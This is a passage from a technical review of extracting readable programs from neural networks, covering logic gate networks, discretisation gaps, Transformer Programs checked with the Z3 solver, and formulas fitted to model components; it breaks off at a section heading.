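The weights wᵢ are the softmax of 16 trainable scores. To classify an image, the network counts the active neurons in the group assigned to each class and picks the class with the highest count. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which leaves an ordinary logic circuit.

Logic gate networks are designed mainly for speed. Petersen and colleagues' best circuit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 61 million gates and reaches 86.29 per cent accuracy. It is a discrete program, but nobody could read it. These networks are useful here because they isolate the rounding step from the rest of the extraction process.

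Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, use a single neuron to show how rounding can go wrong. The neuron gives weight 0.4 to "copy A", 0.3 to "copy B" and 0.3 to OR:

| A | B | Soft neuron | Copy A | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft outputs are closest to OR, but rounding picks "copy A" because it has the largest weight of any single gate. This can happen because the 16 gates overlap. When A is 0 and B is 1, "copy B" and OR both return 1, and their combined weight is greater than that of "copy A", but rounding compares the gates' weights individually. If the rest of the network treats any value above 0.5 as a 1, the soft neuron works as an OR gate, and the rounded neuron gives the wrong answer when A is 0 and B is 1.

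Rüttgers and colleagues fix this by learning the neuron's four outputs directly, one for each combination of inputs, and rounding each to 0 or 1. In the example, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 become 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is OR. The rounding always gives the gate closest to the soft neuron, and each neuron needs four trainable numbers instead of 16.

They tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using a convolutional network with five times the usual number of trainable layers. After rounding, this network was more than 1.3 times as accurate as a network with the original 16 weights per neuron. Before rounding, the original network trailed by only a few per cent, so most of its disadvantage came from the rounding.

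### Measured gaps

For shallower networks, the loss is usually small. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary logic gate networks with six layers of about 64,000 neurons on eight image datasets, compared each soft network with its rounded version, and averaged the results over five runs. Some of the datasets are MNIST-like, with black-and-white images of handwritten characters or, in FashionMNIST, clothing.

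| Dataset | Soft test accuracy (%) | Hard test accuracy (%) | Test gap (points) | Training gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.04 | 50.72 | 1.31 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.86 | 23.10 | 0.76 | 3.05 |
| EMNIST letters | 91.43 | 91.04 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.37 | 90.00 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| EMNIST balanced | 84.57 | 84.28 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| MNIST | 98.33 | 98.16 | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| QMNIST | 98.33 | 98.17 | 0.16 | 0.0 |
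| KMNIST | 97.14 | 97.00 | 0.14 | 0.0 |

"Training gap" in this table means the drop in accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, both versions classify every training image correctly, but the hard network is less accurate on new images. A gap of zero on one set of inputs therefore doesn't mean the two networks compute the same function.

Even on the test images, the difference in accuracy can understate how often the soft and hard models disagree. If rounding turns three correct answers in every hundred wrong and two wrong ones correct, accuracy falls by one point, although five answers have changed. Measuring how faithful the hard model is to the soft one would require comparing their answers image by image.

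Yousefi and colleagues trained networks with six to 12 layers of about 256,000 neurons on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap grew with depth. In the 12-layer network, training had barely moved 49.81 per cent of the neurons towards a single gate. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is zero when one gate has all the weight and about 2.77 when all 16 have equal weight. A new neuron averages about 2.27. They included a neuron in the 49.81 per cent if its entropy was still within or above the range typical of new neurons.

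### Training with hard choices

To reduce the gap, Yousefi and colleagues made the network use hard gates during training. At each step, every neuron adds Gumbel noise to its scores, as in a Transformer Program, but then uses only the gate with the highest noisy score. A hard choice has no useful gradient, so the method borrows the gradient of the soft mixture. This technique is a straight-through estimator, and *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) writes it as

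output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

The function stopgrad leaves a value unchanged but makes gradient descent treat it as a constant. If the soft output is 0.6 and the hard output is 0, the neuron passes on 0.6 + stopgrad(0 − 0.6) = 0. Later layers therefore receive the hard output, while training adjusts the weights as if the neuron had passed on the soft output.

For the 12-layer network, this reduced the discretisation gap by 98 per cent and left no undecided neurons by the same measure. It also reached the ordinary network's best hard accuracy in less than a quarter of the time. However, Yousefi and colleagues limited most experiments to 48 hours on a graphics processor, and the ordinary network was still improving when they stopped, so longer training might have closed some of its gap. Petersen and colleagues write that the weights typically do settle on single gates and that rounding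 then reduces accuracy very little.

Yousefi and colleagues partly credit the noise. Their analysis finds that noise adds a penalty to the loss:

expected loss ≈ loss without noise + (π² / 12τ²) × tr(H)

Here τ is the temperature, and tr(H) measures how sharply the loss curves as the scores change. Training with noise should therefore favour solutions where a small change in the scores has little effect on the loss, so rounding does less damage. But the approximation is most accurate at high temperatures, and the researchers also use it to explain results at low ones, where the terms it leaves out may be large. Also, rounding an undecided neuron isn't a small change. The experimental evidence is stronger. Noise alone narrowed the gap, and hard choices narrowed it further, although they slowed training somewhat.

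If training uses hard choices without noise, as in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, the network being trained is already the final circuit, so there is no gap. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) extends hard selection to the connections, so each neuron also learns which earlier outputs to take as input. This resembles the choice of variables in a Transformer Program.

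Removing the gap by construction doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because the borrowed gradient belongs to a function the network didn't compute. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) compared methods on Boolean logic. One that sampled hard choices committed early to a poor set of operations and got stuck at 88.5 per cent accuracy. Another kept its choices soft, gradually lowered the temperature, and reached 100 per cent with almost discrete weights. The hard method failed because training never found a good model to round. The paper attributes this failure to the discretisation gap, but it isn't a discretisation gap in the usual sense.

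### Why a gap of zero can be misleading

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, separates these sources of loss. Let L be a network's average loss on the task, so lower is better:

- The training gap is L(trained soft network) − L(best possible soft network). It measures how far training fell short of the best soft solution.
- The relaxation gap is L(best possible soft network) − L(best possible circuit). It is zero or negative, because soft networks include every circuit as a special case and may do better by mixing gates.
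- The discretisation gap is L(rounded network) − L(trained soft network). It can have either sign, since rounding sometimes helps.

The three gaps add up to L(rounded network) − L(best possible circuit), which Gerlach calls the discrete optimality gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best soft network has a loss of 0.10 and the best circuit 0.15, while the trained network has a loss of 0.25 both before and after rounding. The discretisation gap is zero, the training gap is 0.15 and the relaxation gap is −0.05. The rounded circuit's loss is therefore 0.10 higher than that of the best circuit, and reporting only the discretisation gap would miss this difference.

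*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes two possible sources of the discretisation gap. The first is replacing a mixture of gates with its highest-weighted gate, and the second is replacing that gate's formula with the true Boolean function. The second makes no difference when the inputs are already 0 or 1, because a × b then gives the same result as AND.

Gerlach also proves that rounding each neuron to its highest-weight gate can produce a bad circuit, even if the soft network is perfect and every neuron puts nearly all its weight on one gate. In a simple case, there are 100 neurons and exactly one should output 1. Each neuron gives weight 0.99 to "always 0" and 0.01 to "always 1", so the soft outputs add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is correct. Rounding sets every neuron to "always 0", and the total drops to 0. In the best circuit, one neuron uses its lower-weight gate,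 but rounding each neuron separately never selects that gate. With a million neurons, each could give weight 0.999999 to "always 0" and the error would be just as large.

The discretisation gap is large in this example, so measuring it would reveal the problem. The example shows that rounding can be unsafe even when every choice is nearly certain, contrary to a common assumption. It depends on all 100 small errors pointing in the same direction. Gerlach's experiments help show how much certainty matters in real networks.

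Gerlach trained convolutional logic gate networks on CIFAR-10, then fixed one neuron at a time to its most probable gate and measured the effect on the loss. The neuron's entropy predicted this effect only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and architecture. A gradient-based estimate predicted it much better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99. But when Gerlach used the same estimate to look for better gates, the loss often increased. When the search was restricted to gates close to the neuron's soft output, the apparent improvements disappeared on separate data. This method therefore doesn't reliably find better circuits, though they may exist.

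Fixing gates before the end of training gave better results than rounding everything afterwards. In one small network, fixing every gate two-thirds of the way through training gave a final accuracy of 66.41 per cent, compared with 64.63 per cent for rounding at the end. A larger version improved from 67.67 to 69.26 per cent. Gerlach attributes such gains to the network adapting to discrete values as training continues. But the small network still gained when its connections also stopped changing, and the paper doesn't explain what such a network could still learn. Part of the gain may come from ending the soft training early.

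### Accuracy lost while training Transformer Programs

The losses in Transformer Programs can be much larger. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer model, with 24 attention heads and eight feed-forward blocks per layer, to add two numbers of one or two digits each. After 71 of 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, the soft model got 90.50 per cent of whole answers right, while the program extracted at that point got 14.16 per cent right on 5,000 examples.

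These two numbers were scored slightly differently. The soft model also had to produce the correct filler symbol in unused answer positions, while the program was scored only on the digits of the answer. The program's test was easier, so the difference in scoring can't explain the drop. But the drop looks steeper than it would if each digit were scored separately, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If errors in a three-digit answer were independent, a fall from 90.50 to 14.16 per cent would correspond to a fall from about 97 to 52 per cent per digit.

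The model was also far from discrete at epoch 71. If the temperature followed the usual schedule over the 500 epochs, it was still about 1.3, high enough to leave options with similar scores mixed. Rounding such a model discards a great deal, so the 14.16 per cent is weak evidence of what a finished program can do.

Finishing the training raised the program's accuracy to 56.12 per cent, far above that of the program from epoch 71 but still 34.38 points below the soft model's peak. At the final temperature of 0.01, the soft and hard models should be almost identical, so comparing them would probably show little or no discretisation gap. The soft model had already lost accuracy as training forced it towards discrete choices, so much of the final loss would count as a training gap in Gerlach's terms.

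Soft accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which model to extract. In the same set of runs, the model with the best final score, 69.60 per cent, did not have the highest peak soft accuracy. The architecture may not be the main obstacle. Lee and colleagues hand-wrote a correct addition program that needs four layers for two-digit numbers, as many as the trained model has, although their program pads every number to the same length.

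The evidence is clearer for double histogram, the task of reporting, for each symbol in the input, how many different symbols occur as often as it does. Lee and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their random seeds. All five soft models exceeded 99.89 per cent accuracy on whole answers at some point, but their final programs scored 32.01, 77.28, 92.10, 96.90 and 100 per cent.

The perfect score shows that this architecture can represent a discrete program that gets every sampled test answer right. The other four runs searched the same set of programs and came close to perfect accuracy with soft choices, but did not keep that accuracy when the choices became discrete. Reporting only the best seed would hide how often this drop happens, and reporting only the peak accuracy with soft choices would leave it out entirely.

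Changes to the training process have not reliably solved the problem. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues raised and lowered the temperature in three cycles. Average token accuracy was 55.38 per cent, compared with 81.78 per cent for the usual schedule, though the training data also differed. For addition, they added a penalty for undecided choices, used more data and trained for twice as many epochs. Average token accuracy rose from 91.61 to 93.03 per cent, but results got worse for the seed that had done best without these changes.

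### How the Discrete Transformer compares

The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* seems to avoid these losses on several small tasks. Its variables are single numbers instead of categories, and training lowers its temperature from 10 to 0.1. *Weights to Code* tracked the hard model's loss minus the soft model's loss throughout training. It also recorded how often the model's top choice of which variable to read matched its top choice at the end of training. This share must reach 100 per cent at the last epoch by definition, so it is informative only in how early it gets there.

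On five tasks, the soft loss fell first, and the gap between the hard and soft losses narrowed slightly later, as the choices settled. The delay was longer on two physics tasks, one of them about motion on a spring. A model that solves its task while soft but performs badly when rounded can therefore still become a good discrete model. If Lee and colleagues had tested only the program from epoch 71, they could not have known whether their addition model would do the same.

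Slower annealing also helped when the model was larger than necessary. On the spring task, a four-layer model had a mean squared error of 3.69 × 10⁻³ after 25 epochs of annealing, 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ after 50 and 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ after 100. The researchers suggest that the extra time lets redundant components settle on a valid solution. Slow annealing is not always enough, since Lee and colleagues' addition model had 500 epochs and still lost much of its accuracy.

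The contrast can't show that the Discrete Transformer's design is better at becoming discrete, because too many other things differ. The sum and parity tasks depend on only two neighbouring numbers, and the spring task has a short formula:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

The main experiments used one or two layers with two or three heads each, far fewer than the addition model. The curves also measure loss on numerical predictions, where a slightly wrong number adds little to the loss. But in an addition problem, a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

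Numbers may also be easier than categories to mix without harm, since a mixture of two different categories is not itself a category. Larger Discrete Transformers often contain several heads that retrieve the same earlier value. Mixing two identical values gives the same value, so choosing either one changes nothing.

The researchers also extracted programs from the checkpoint with the best validation performance, whereas Lee and colleagues used the final checkpoint by default. The extracted programs were fully accurate on all five tasks in the curves, so the curves don't show what happens when the method fails. Separating the effect of the architecture from these differences would require training both kinds of model on the same tasks and scoring the hard model from every seed.

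## Testing programs on complete answers and on every possible input

Comparing a soft model with its hard version shows how much was lost in rounding, but not whether the hard model solves its task. Lee and colleagues tested this on nine algorithmic tasks. For each task they trained 48 configurations, varying the number of layers from one to four, as well as the numbers of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They trained each configuration with five random seeds, for a total of 2,160 models.

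Seven of the tasks come from Friedman and colleagues. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues reproduced the original experiments and added two addition tasks in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*. Both groups reported token accuracy, the share of output positions that are correct. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, the share of answers with every position correct. The table gives results for their selected best model on each task, before they changed the training.

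| Task | Required answer | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | How often each symbol occurs | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | The symbols in ascending order | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reversal | The symbols in reverse order | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Dyck 1 | Whether the brackets so far balance, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Dyck 2 | The same, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 |
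| Double histogram | How many symbols share each symbol's count | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Addition with hints | The sum, with letters marking each digit's place | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Frequency ranking | The distinct symbols, most frequent first | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers of one or two digits | 75.12 | 2.73 |

### Why nearly right answers are mostly wrong

Token accuracy is the share of positions that are right, and sequence accuracy is the share of answers that are right in every position. If each answer has seven positions, a token accuracy of 90 per cent is compatible with any sequence accuracy between 30 and 90 per cent, depending on how the errors are distributed. Sequence accuracy is 90 per cent if the errors cluster so that each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If errors are independent, it is tⁿ, where t is token accuracy and n is the number of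 positions, which gives 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If no answer contains more than one error, it is 1 − n(1 − t), or 30 per cent.

The errors in the audit were spread across many answers. Frequency ranking has up to seven scored positions, so independent errors would give a sequence accuracy of at least 27 per cent, but the actual figure was 16.45. Addition has at most five, so independent errors would give at least 24 per cent, but only 2.73 per cent of sums were entirely correct. Token accuracy on these tasks also counts the filler symbols in unused answer positions, which a model may get right without getting any digit right.

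Selecting a model by token accuracy can even lead to the wrong choice. Lee and colleagues selected their frequency-ranking model this way, although the best seed reached 19.1 per cent sequence accuracy. Results also varied widely between seeds. On addition, three of the five produced no fully correct answers.

The addition scores aren't comparable with those of Oosterlaar and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues found two faults in the program that generated the data. It treated each whole answer as a single token, and it limited the second number to one digit.

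### Searching for a wrong answer

Perfect sequence accuracy on a sample leaves the other inputs untested, so Lee and colleagues also looked for errors with Z3, an SMT solver. This kind of program takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and searches for values that satisfy all of them. If none exist, it can often prove that.

For a histogram program with seven input symbols, the search works as follows:

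1. Seven variables, x₁ to x₇, stand for the input, and each can be any of six symbols.
2. Formulas for the hard model's attention rules, lookup tables and classifier weights determine its answers, y₁ to y₇.
3. A further condition states that at least one answer is wrong: for some position i, yᵢ differs from the number of positions j where xⱼ = xᵢ.
4. Z3 searches for an input that satisfies all these conditions.

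If Z3 finds an input that the encoded model gets wrong, the researchers run the extracted Python program on it and count an error only if the Python answer is also wrong. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the encoded model has no errors for inputs of that length and alphabet. A search that runs out of time or attempts is inconclusive.

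Running the Python program protects against false alarms, but not against missed errors. If a formula gives the right answer where the program gives a wrong one, Z3 will report no violation and there will be no input to run. The specification can also be faulty. For frequency ranking, the encoded condition required the program to list every distinct symbol from most to least frequent, but it left out the rule for ties. For the input 5, 4, 5, 4, 1, the right answer is 5, 4, 1 because 5 appears first, but 4, 5, 1 would also pass. Any violation of this condition is a real error, but finding no violation would not have shown that the program was correct.

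Widely used tools miss errors in this way. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 ordinary networks with 206 planted errors that standard searches could not find. They then ran leading verifiers on these networks and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The field's annual competition now includes a version of this test (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Planting errors in Transformer Programs would similarly show how far to trust Lee and colleagues' encoding when it finds no errors.

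Rounding can also cause a mismatch. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. Rounding is less of a problem for a Transformer Program, because it can affect only the classifier's final sum.

When there are few possible inputs, researchers can run the model on every one and avoid the encoding. They still need a correct specification to compare the answers with.

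### The histogram failure and its repair

The selected histogram program gave the correct output for every sampled test input. Z3 then found that it fails when the input is seven copies of the symbol 4. The program outputs six at every position because seven is missing from its list of possible outputs. That list comes from the training data, which contained no example with a count of seven.

The data has this gap because seven symbols drawn at random from six are all the same only once in 46,656 draws, and Lee and colleagues requested 20,000 examples. The test sample came from the same process, so it was likely to miss the same case.

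To find out how common such failures were, they ran another model with the same configuration on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols. It failed on 42 inputs: all six with seven equal symbols, and 36 of the 216 in which the most common symbol occurs six times. The missing answer explains only the first group, because six was already on the list of answers. A random test of 2,000 of these inputs would miss all 42 failures about 78 per cent of the time.

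Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that 45 per cent of the examples came from a generator of high counts, which mostly produced inputs whose symbols were all equal. They retrained the whole model with five seeds, and all five hard models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. The retrained models probably saw most of the formerly failing inputs during training. This overlap would spoil an ordinary test of generalisation, but it does not weaken this result, because the check covered every possible input.

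The exhaustive check ran the hard models, not the extracted Python, so it covers the Python programs only if the conversion is exact. Reading the code helped diagnose the error by showing that the count was right and the list of answers was wrong. But an ordinary classifier also has a fixed list of possible answers, and anyone could notice that seven was missing from it.

### Repairs that worked less well

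The selected sorting program also scored perfectly on sampled tests, but it turned 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Lee and colleagues tried the same repair on sorting as on histogram. For each of the five retrained models, the table shows how many of the 19,530 inputs of one to six symbols the model got wrong.

| Training data | Failures by seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
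| 45% high counts | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% high counts | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| Distinct random inputs plus hard cases, 30% | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| Distinct random inputs plus hard cases, 50% | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

At 45 per cent, the extra high counts fixed every input of six equal symbols but caused more failures on other inputs. Lee and colleagues' analysis suggested that repeated copies of the hard inputs had pushed other inputs out of the training data. When they kept a varied set of random inputs and added the hard ones to it, one model passed every input. With the same seed, raising the share of hard inputs from 30 to 50 per cent led to 14 failures.

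That one success came from about 30 exploratory retraining runs. The chosen model sorts all 19,530 possible inputs correctly, so picking the best of about 30 models did not inflate its score, as it would have if the test had covered only a sample of inputs. The low success rate shows that training seldom finds a correct sorting program, even though the architecture can represent one.

Addition improved more but remained unreliable. Lee and colleagues changed the mix of one-digit and two-digit numbers, used more data and enlarged the model's variables, which raised sequence accuracy from 2.73 to 58.48 per cent. With more attention heads and a different training time, the best model reached 76.30 per cent, but it still gives 31 for 19 + 22, which is the sum without the carry. Accuracy for the version with hints rose from 39.66 to 84.22 per cent, but its program gives 107 for 9 + 99.

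There are at most 12,100 such addition problems, even if 07 and 7 count as different inputs. The researchers requested 50,000 examples, so the training data probably contained most of the problems, and many of the remaining errors must be on sums the model was trained on. More examples of the same kind are unlikely to fix them.

For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues used a larger model and more data containing many more ties. The reported sequence accuracy rose to 57.60 per cent, but this was the soft model's score on a test set that also contained more ties. Across the nine tasks, they found wrong answers in six of the selected final models. They found none for histogram, sorting or double histogram within the lengths they checked.

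### What checking costs

Solver searches quickly become slow as inputs get longer. For double histogram, Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to check inputs of length seven, including the start marker. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

Only 46,656 inputs have length seven, so the solver covered the equivalent of about eight per second. Every clean result in the audit covers fewer than 340,000 inputs, so running the program on all of them could have established the same results.

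A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to run them all, as with the strings of 15 brackets in the Dyck 2 task. There, the solver Z3 found a string that the selected program gets wrong, but the program had already failed on about 4 per cent of sampled strings. On a deeper Dyck 2 model, the solver ran out of time. It has not yet certified a Transformer Program over a set of inputs too large to enumerate.

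### The same test on an ordinary network

Any model, discrete or not, can be tested exhaustively if the set of inputs is finite and there is a way to recognise right answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 ordinary one-layer transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They treated each network as a black box and ran it on all 64⁴ inputs. That is almost 17 million, about 50 times as many as in the histogram check. Average accuracy over the full set was 99.92 per cent.

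They chose four numbers because a fifth would have multiplied the number of inputs by 64, more than they could feasibly run. They also used what they had learned about the weights to write a proof that needed about four million times fewer operations. But it guaranteed an average accuracy of only 95.31 per cent, because they had to assume the worst case for the parts of the network they could not explain.

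Ordinary networks also make rare errors that tests on samples miss. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. They accepted a model only if it made no errors on two large fixed checks, then tested it on number pairs it had never seen. Of the 150 accepted models at each size, 1 made errors with 8-bit numbers, 10 with 10-bit numbers and 44 with 12-bit numbers.

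The ten faulty 10-bit models made between 1 and 29 errors each on 3,145,728 test examples, and no two failed on the same example. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but random sampling would need 3,010,601 for a 95 per cent chance of exposing them all. That is nearly the whole test set, so running every example, as the researchers did, takes little more work.

They also prove that examples alone can be very weak evidence when there are too many inputs to run. Their proof starts with a correct circuit of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough. One extra gate can override the circuit's answer whenever t chosen input bits match a particular pattern. There are 2ᵗ patterns, each giving a different faulty circuit, and a single example can rule out only one of them, so ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ examples. The result applies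 to a tester who sees only inputs and answers, since someone who can inspect the circuit may find the extra gate immediately.

Discreteness makes that kind of inspection easier to automate. Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so a solver must handle difficult nonlinear formulas. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports that direct encodings of circuits from a GPT-2-sized model were intractable for this reason. The paper makes one circuit checkable by replacing the circuit's attention with a small program and removing the model's normalisation steps. The resulting proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and applies to the altered model, not the original.

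Logic gate networks are already Boolean formulas, so they need no such changes. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to check whether changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could change a confident prediction. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. The solver finished within eight hours for every network on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, about credit risk, it failed to do so once layers had more than 100 gates, which shows that an exact encoding does not guarantee an answer in reasonable time.

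### Longer inputs

Testing every input up to a maximum length does not show whether a program works on longer ones. The five repaired histogram models were trained on inputs of at most seven symbols, so none of them can output eight. Even if their position variables had room for another symbol, they would fail on eight copies of one symbol for the same reason that the original failed on seven. The double-histogram check did not cover even the full training range, which included inputs of eight symbols.

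A discrete program can have a guarantee for inputs of every length if its language defines its behavior at all of them. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a relative of RASP in which programs compare running counts. To check for balanced brackets, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records whether the closing ones ever outnumbered the opening ones. It accepts the string if that never happened and the final counts are equal. Because the program updates the same few values after each symbol, a proof can show that any update preserves a property, instead of treating each length separately.

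Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and use an existing checker to compare each program with a specification. The checker can prove that the two agree on inputs of every length or return a string on which they differ. No method can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable. When Jiang and colleagues searched for smaller programs equivalent to 18 given ones, they found one and proved it equivalent in 15 cases within their limit of 300 seconds.

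Jiang and colleagues searched for these programs directly, by making small random changes to candidates and testing them on examples. They did not extract the programs from trained transformers, and they know of no way to constrain a transformer so that a C-RASP program could be extracted from it.

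## Programs fitted to a trained model and compared on sampled inputs

When researchers have no exact way to convert a model into code, they can fit a program to it. They record what the model or its components do on a set of inputs, search for short code that reproduces the record, and compare the code with the model on further inputs. A Transformer Program's code is equivalent to the hard model because the converter lists every input that each component can receive. Fitting a program comes with no such guarantee, so researchers have to measure how often the program agrees with the model.

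If a program and a model disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance of finding no disagreement in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. So if they agree on all 1,000 inputs in a random sample, a disagreement rate above 0.3 per cent is unlikely. This conclusion applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

Fitting can produce much shorter code than exact conversion. If a component adds its two inputs, an exact converter may print a table of 256 results, whereas a search for formulas can find a + b.

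### How the Discrete Transformer works

*Weights to Code* combines a constrained architecture with program fitting. Each variable in the Discrete Transformer's residual stream is a single number, so the input 7 enters as 7. As in a Transformer Program, every component appends its output as a new variable, and annealing pushes each component towards reading specific variables instead of a blend of them.

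An attention head works as a pointer that selects the earlier position with the highest score. To score a position, the head compares a query number with the key number there and adds a learned bias that depends on how far away the position is. Single numbers are too simple for the usual comparison, so the head first turns each one into a vector. It divides the range of possible numbers into bins, learns a vector for each boundary, and interpolates between the vectors for the two nearest boundaries. But the output is always the raw number at the selected position, so heads can move numbers without altering them.

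All the arithmetic happens in small feed-forward networks called sub-MLPs. Each normally reads two variables and returns one number. The model's answer is a weighted sum of all the variables in the final residual stream.

The limit of two inputs keeps each sub-MLP simple enough for a formula search, but some tasks need more inputs. With two inputs, a small model failed to learn the parity of three bits, with a typical error of 0.47. The error fell to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with three inputs, then rose to 0.002 with four because the search had more possible formulas to consider.

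### Fitting code to each part

The researchers fit the attention heads and the sub-MLPs separately. For each head, they use the validation data to test whether it attends at a fixed offset, such as "always one position back", or to a windowed extremum, such as "the largest of the last two values". If a large enough share of the attention follows one of these patterns, the program includes that pattern as a rule without exceptions, even if the head sometimes deviates from it.

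Some heads match neither pattern. In the benchmark tasks, the outputs of these heads were either negligible in size or not used by later components, so the program could leave them out. Other tasks need other patterns. For a task that looks up a value by its key, the researchers added a test for heads that attend to an equal key.

For the sub-MLPs, they use symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The search tool, PySR, repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate formulas, favouring those that are accurate and short. To build the final program, they start from the weighted sum at the output, drop variables with very small weights, and work backwards, replacing each remaining variable with its rule or formula.

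Redundant heads in larger models lengthen the code. A penalty on the output weights during training shortened the programs for three tasks from 78 lines to 22, from 85 to 42, and from 96 to 34.

The attention rules, the formulas and the dropped variables can each make the program differ from the trained model. *Weights to Code* acknowledges this by describing its aim as "abstract program recovery" and contrasting that aim with the faithful conversion of Transformer Programs.

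### A worked example: the parity of two bits

In one task, the model must output 1 if exactly one of the current bit x and the previous bit y is 1. The extracted code, with coefficients rounded to two decimal places, amounts to this:

```
V0 = x
V1 = y        (first head, one position back)
V2 = y        (second head, also one position back)
V3 = 3.57 (V1 − 0.41)(V0 − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 V3 + 0.17 V0 + 0.10 V2 + 0.07 V1
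```

Multiplying out the fourth line gives V3 ≈ 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01. Substituting this into the last line gives

output ≈ 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.006.

An algebra program then simplifies the code to x + y − 2xy, which is an exact formula for parity.

| x | y | Printed code | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.014 | 0 |

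Simplification rounds 0.99 up to 1 and removes the constant 0.006. Neither change matters here, because the printed code also gives the right answer once its output is rounded to the nearest whole number. The printed code's typical error is about 0.008, while the reported error of the extracted programs is about 0.000001. Most of this difference probably comes from printing only two decimal places.

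The formula is less reliable as a description of how the sub-MLP works. Suppose the sub-MLP uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is the example activation in *Weights to Code*. A small ReLU network can only compute functions made of flat pieces, but the formula's xy term makes it curved. The network and the formula can therefore agree on the four pairs of bits but must differ at most points between them. The formula |x − y| also fits the four cases and is made of flat pieces. At x = y = 0.5 it gives 0, whereas x + y − 2xy gives 0.5. Both formulas are behaviourally faithful on bits, so testing the four cases can't determine which is closer to the network's calculation.

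The program for running totals modulo 3 shows how far a fitted formula can be from the rule that it imitates. If a is the previous total, b is the new number and s is their sum, the printed code reduces to

output ≈ −0.53 [1.25/(s + 0.59) + 1.05/(s − 2.53) − 1.69] + 0.16a + 0.15b.

With a and b between 0 and 2, s runs from 0 to 4, and the code returns 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 to within 0.02. It does not compute a remainder. PySR's default operators include division but no remainder, so the search produced a curve through those five points. For a = 2 and b = 3, the right answer is 2, but the curve gives about 1.3.

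The code for running totals also works for only one sequence length. The model's input is ten numbers followed by the totals so far. To compute the next total, the program for ordinary sums adds the latest total to the number nine positions before it, which is the next number in the list. With 12 numbers, the next number would be 11 positions back, so the same code would add the wrong one.

Different programs can also give identical outputs. On the spring task, the model usually learns yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. With the two most recent outputs hidden, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. The second formula follows from the first by substituting yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁. Comparing outputs can't distinguish the two programs, but checking which positions the heads point to can.

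### Successes and failures

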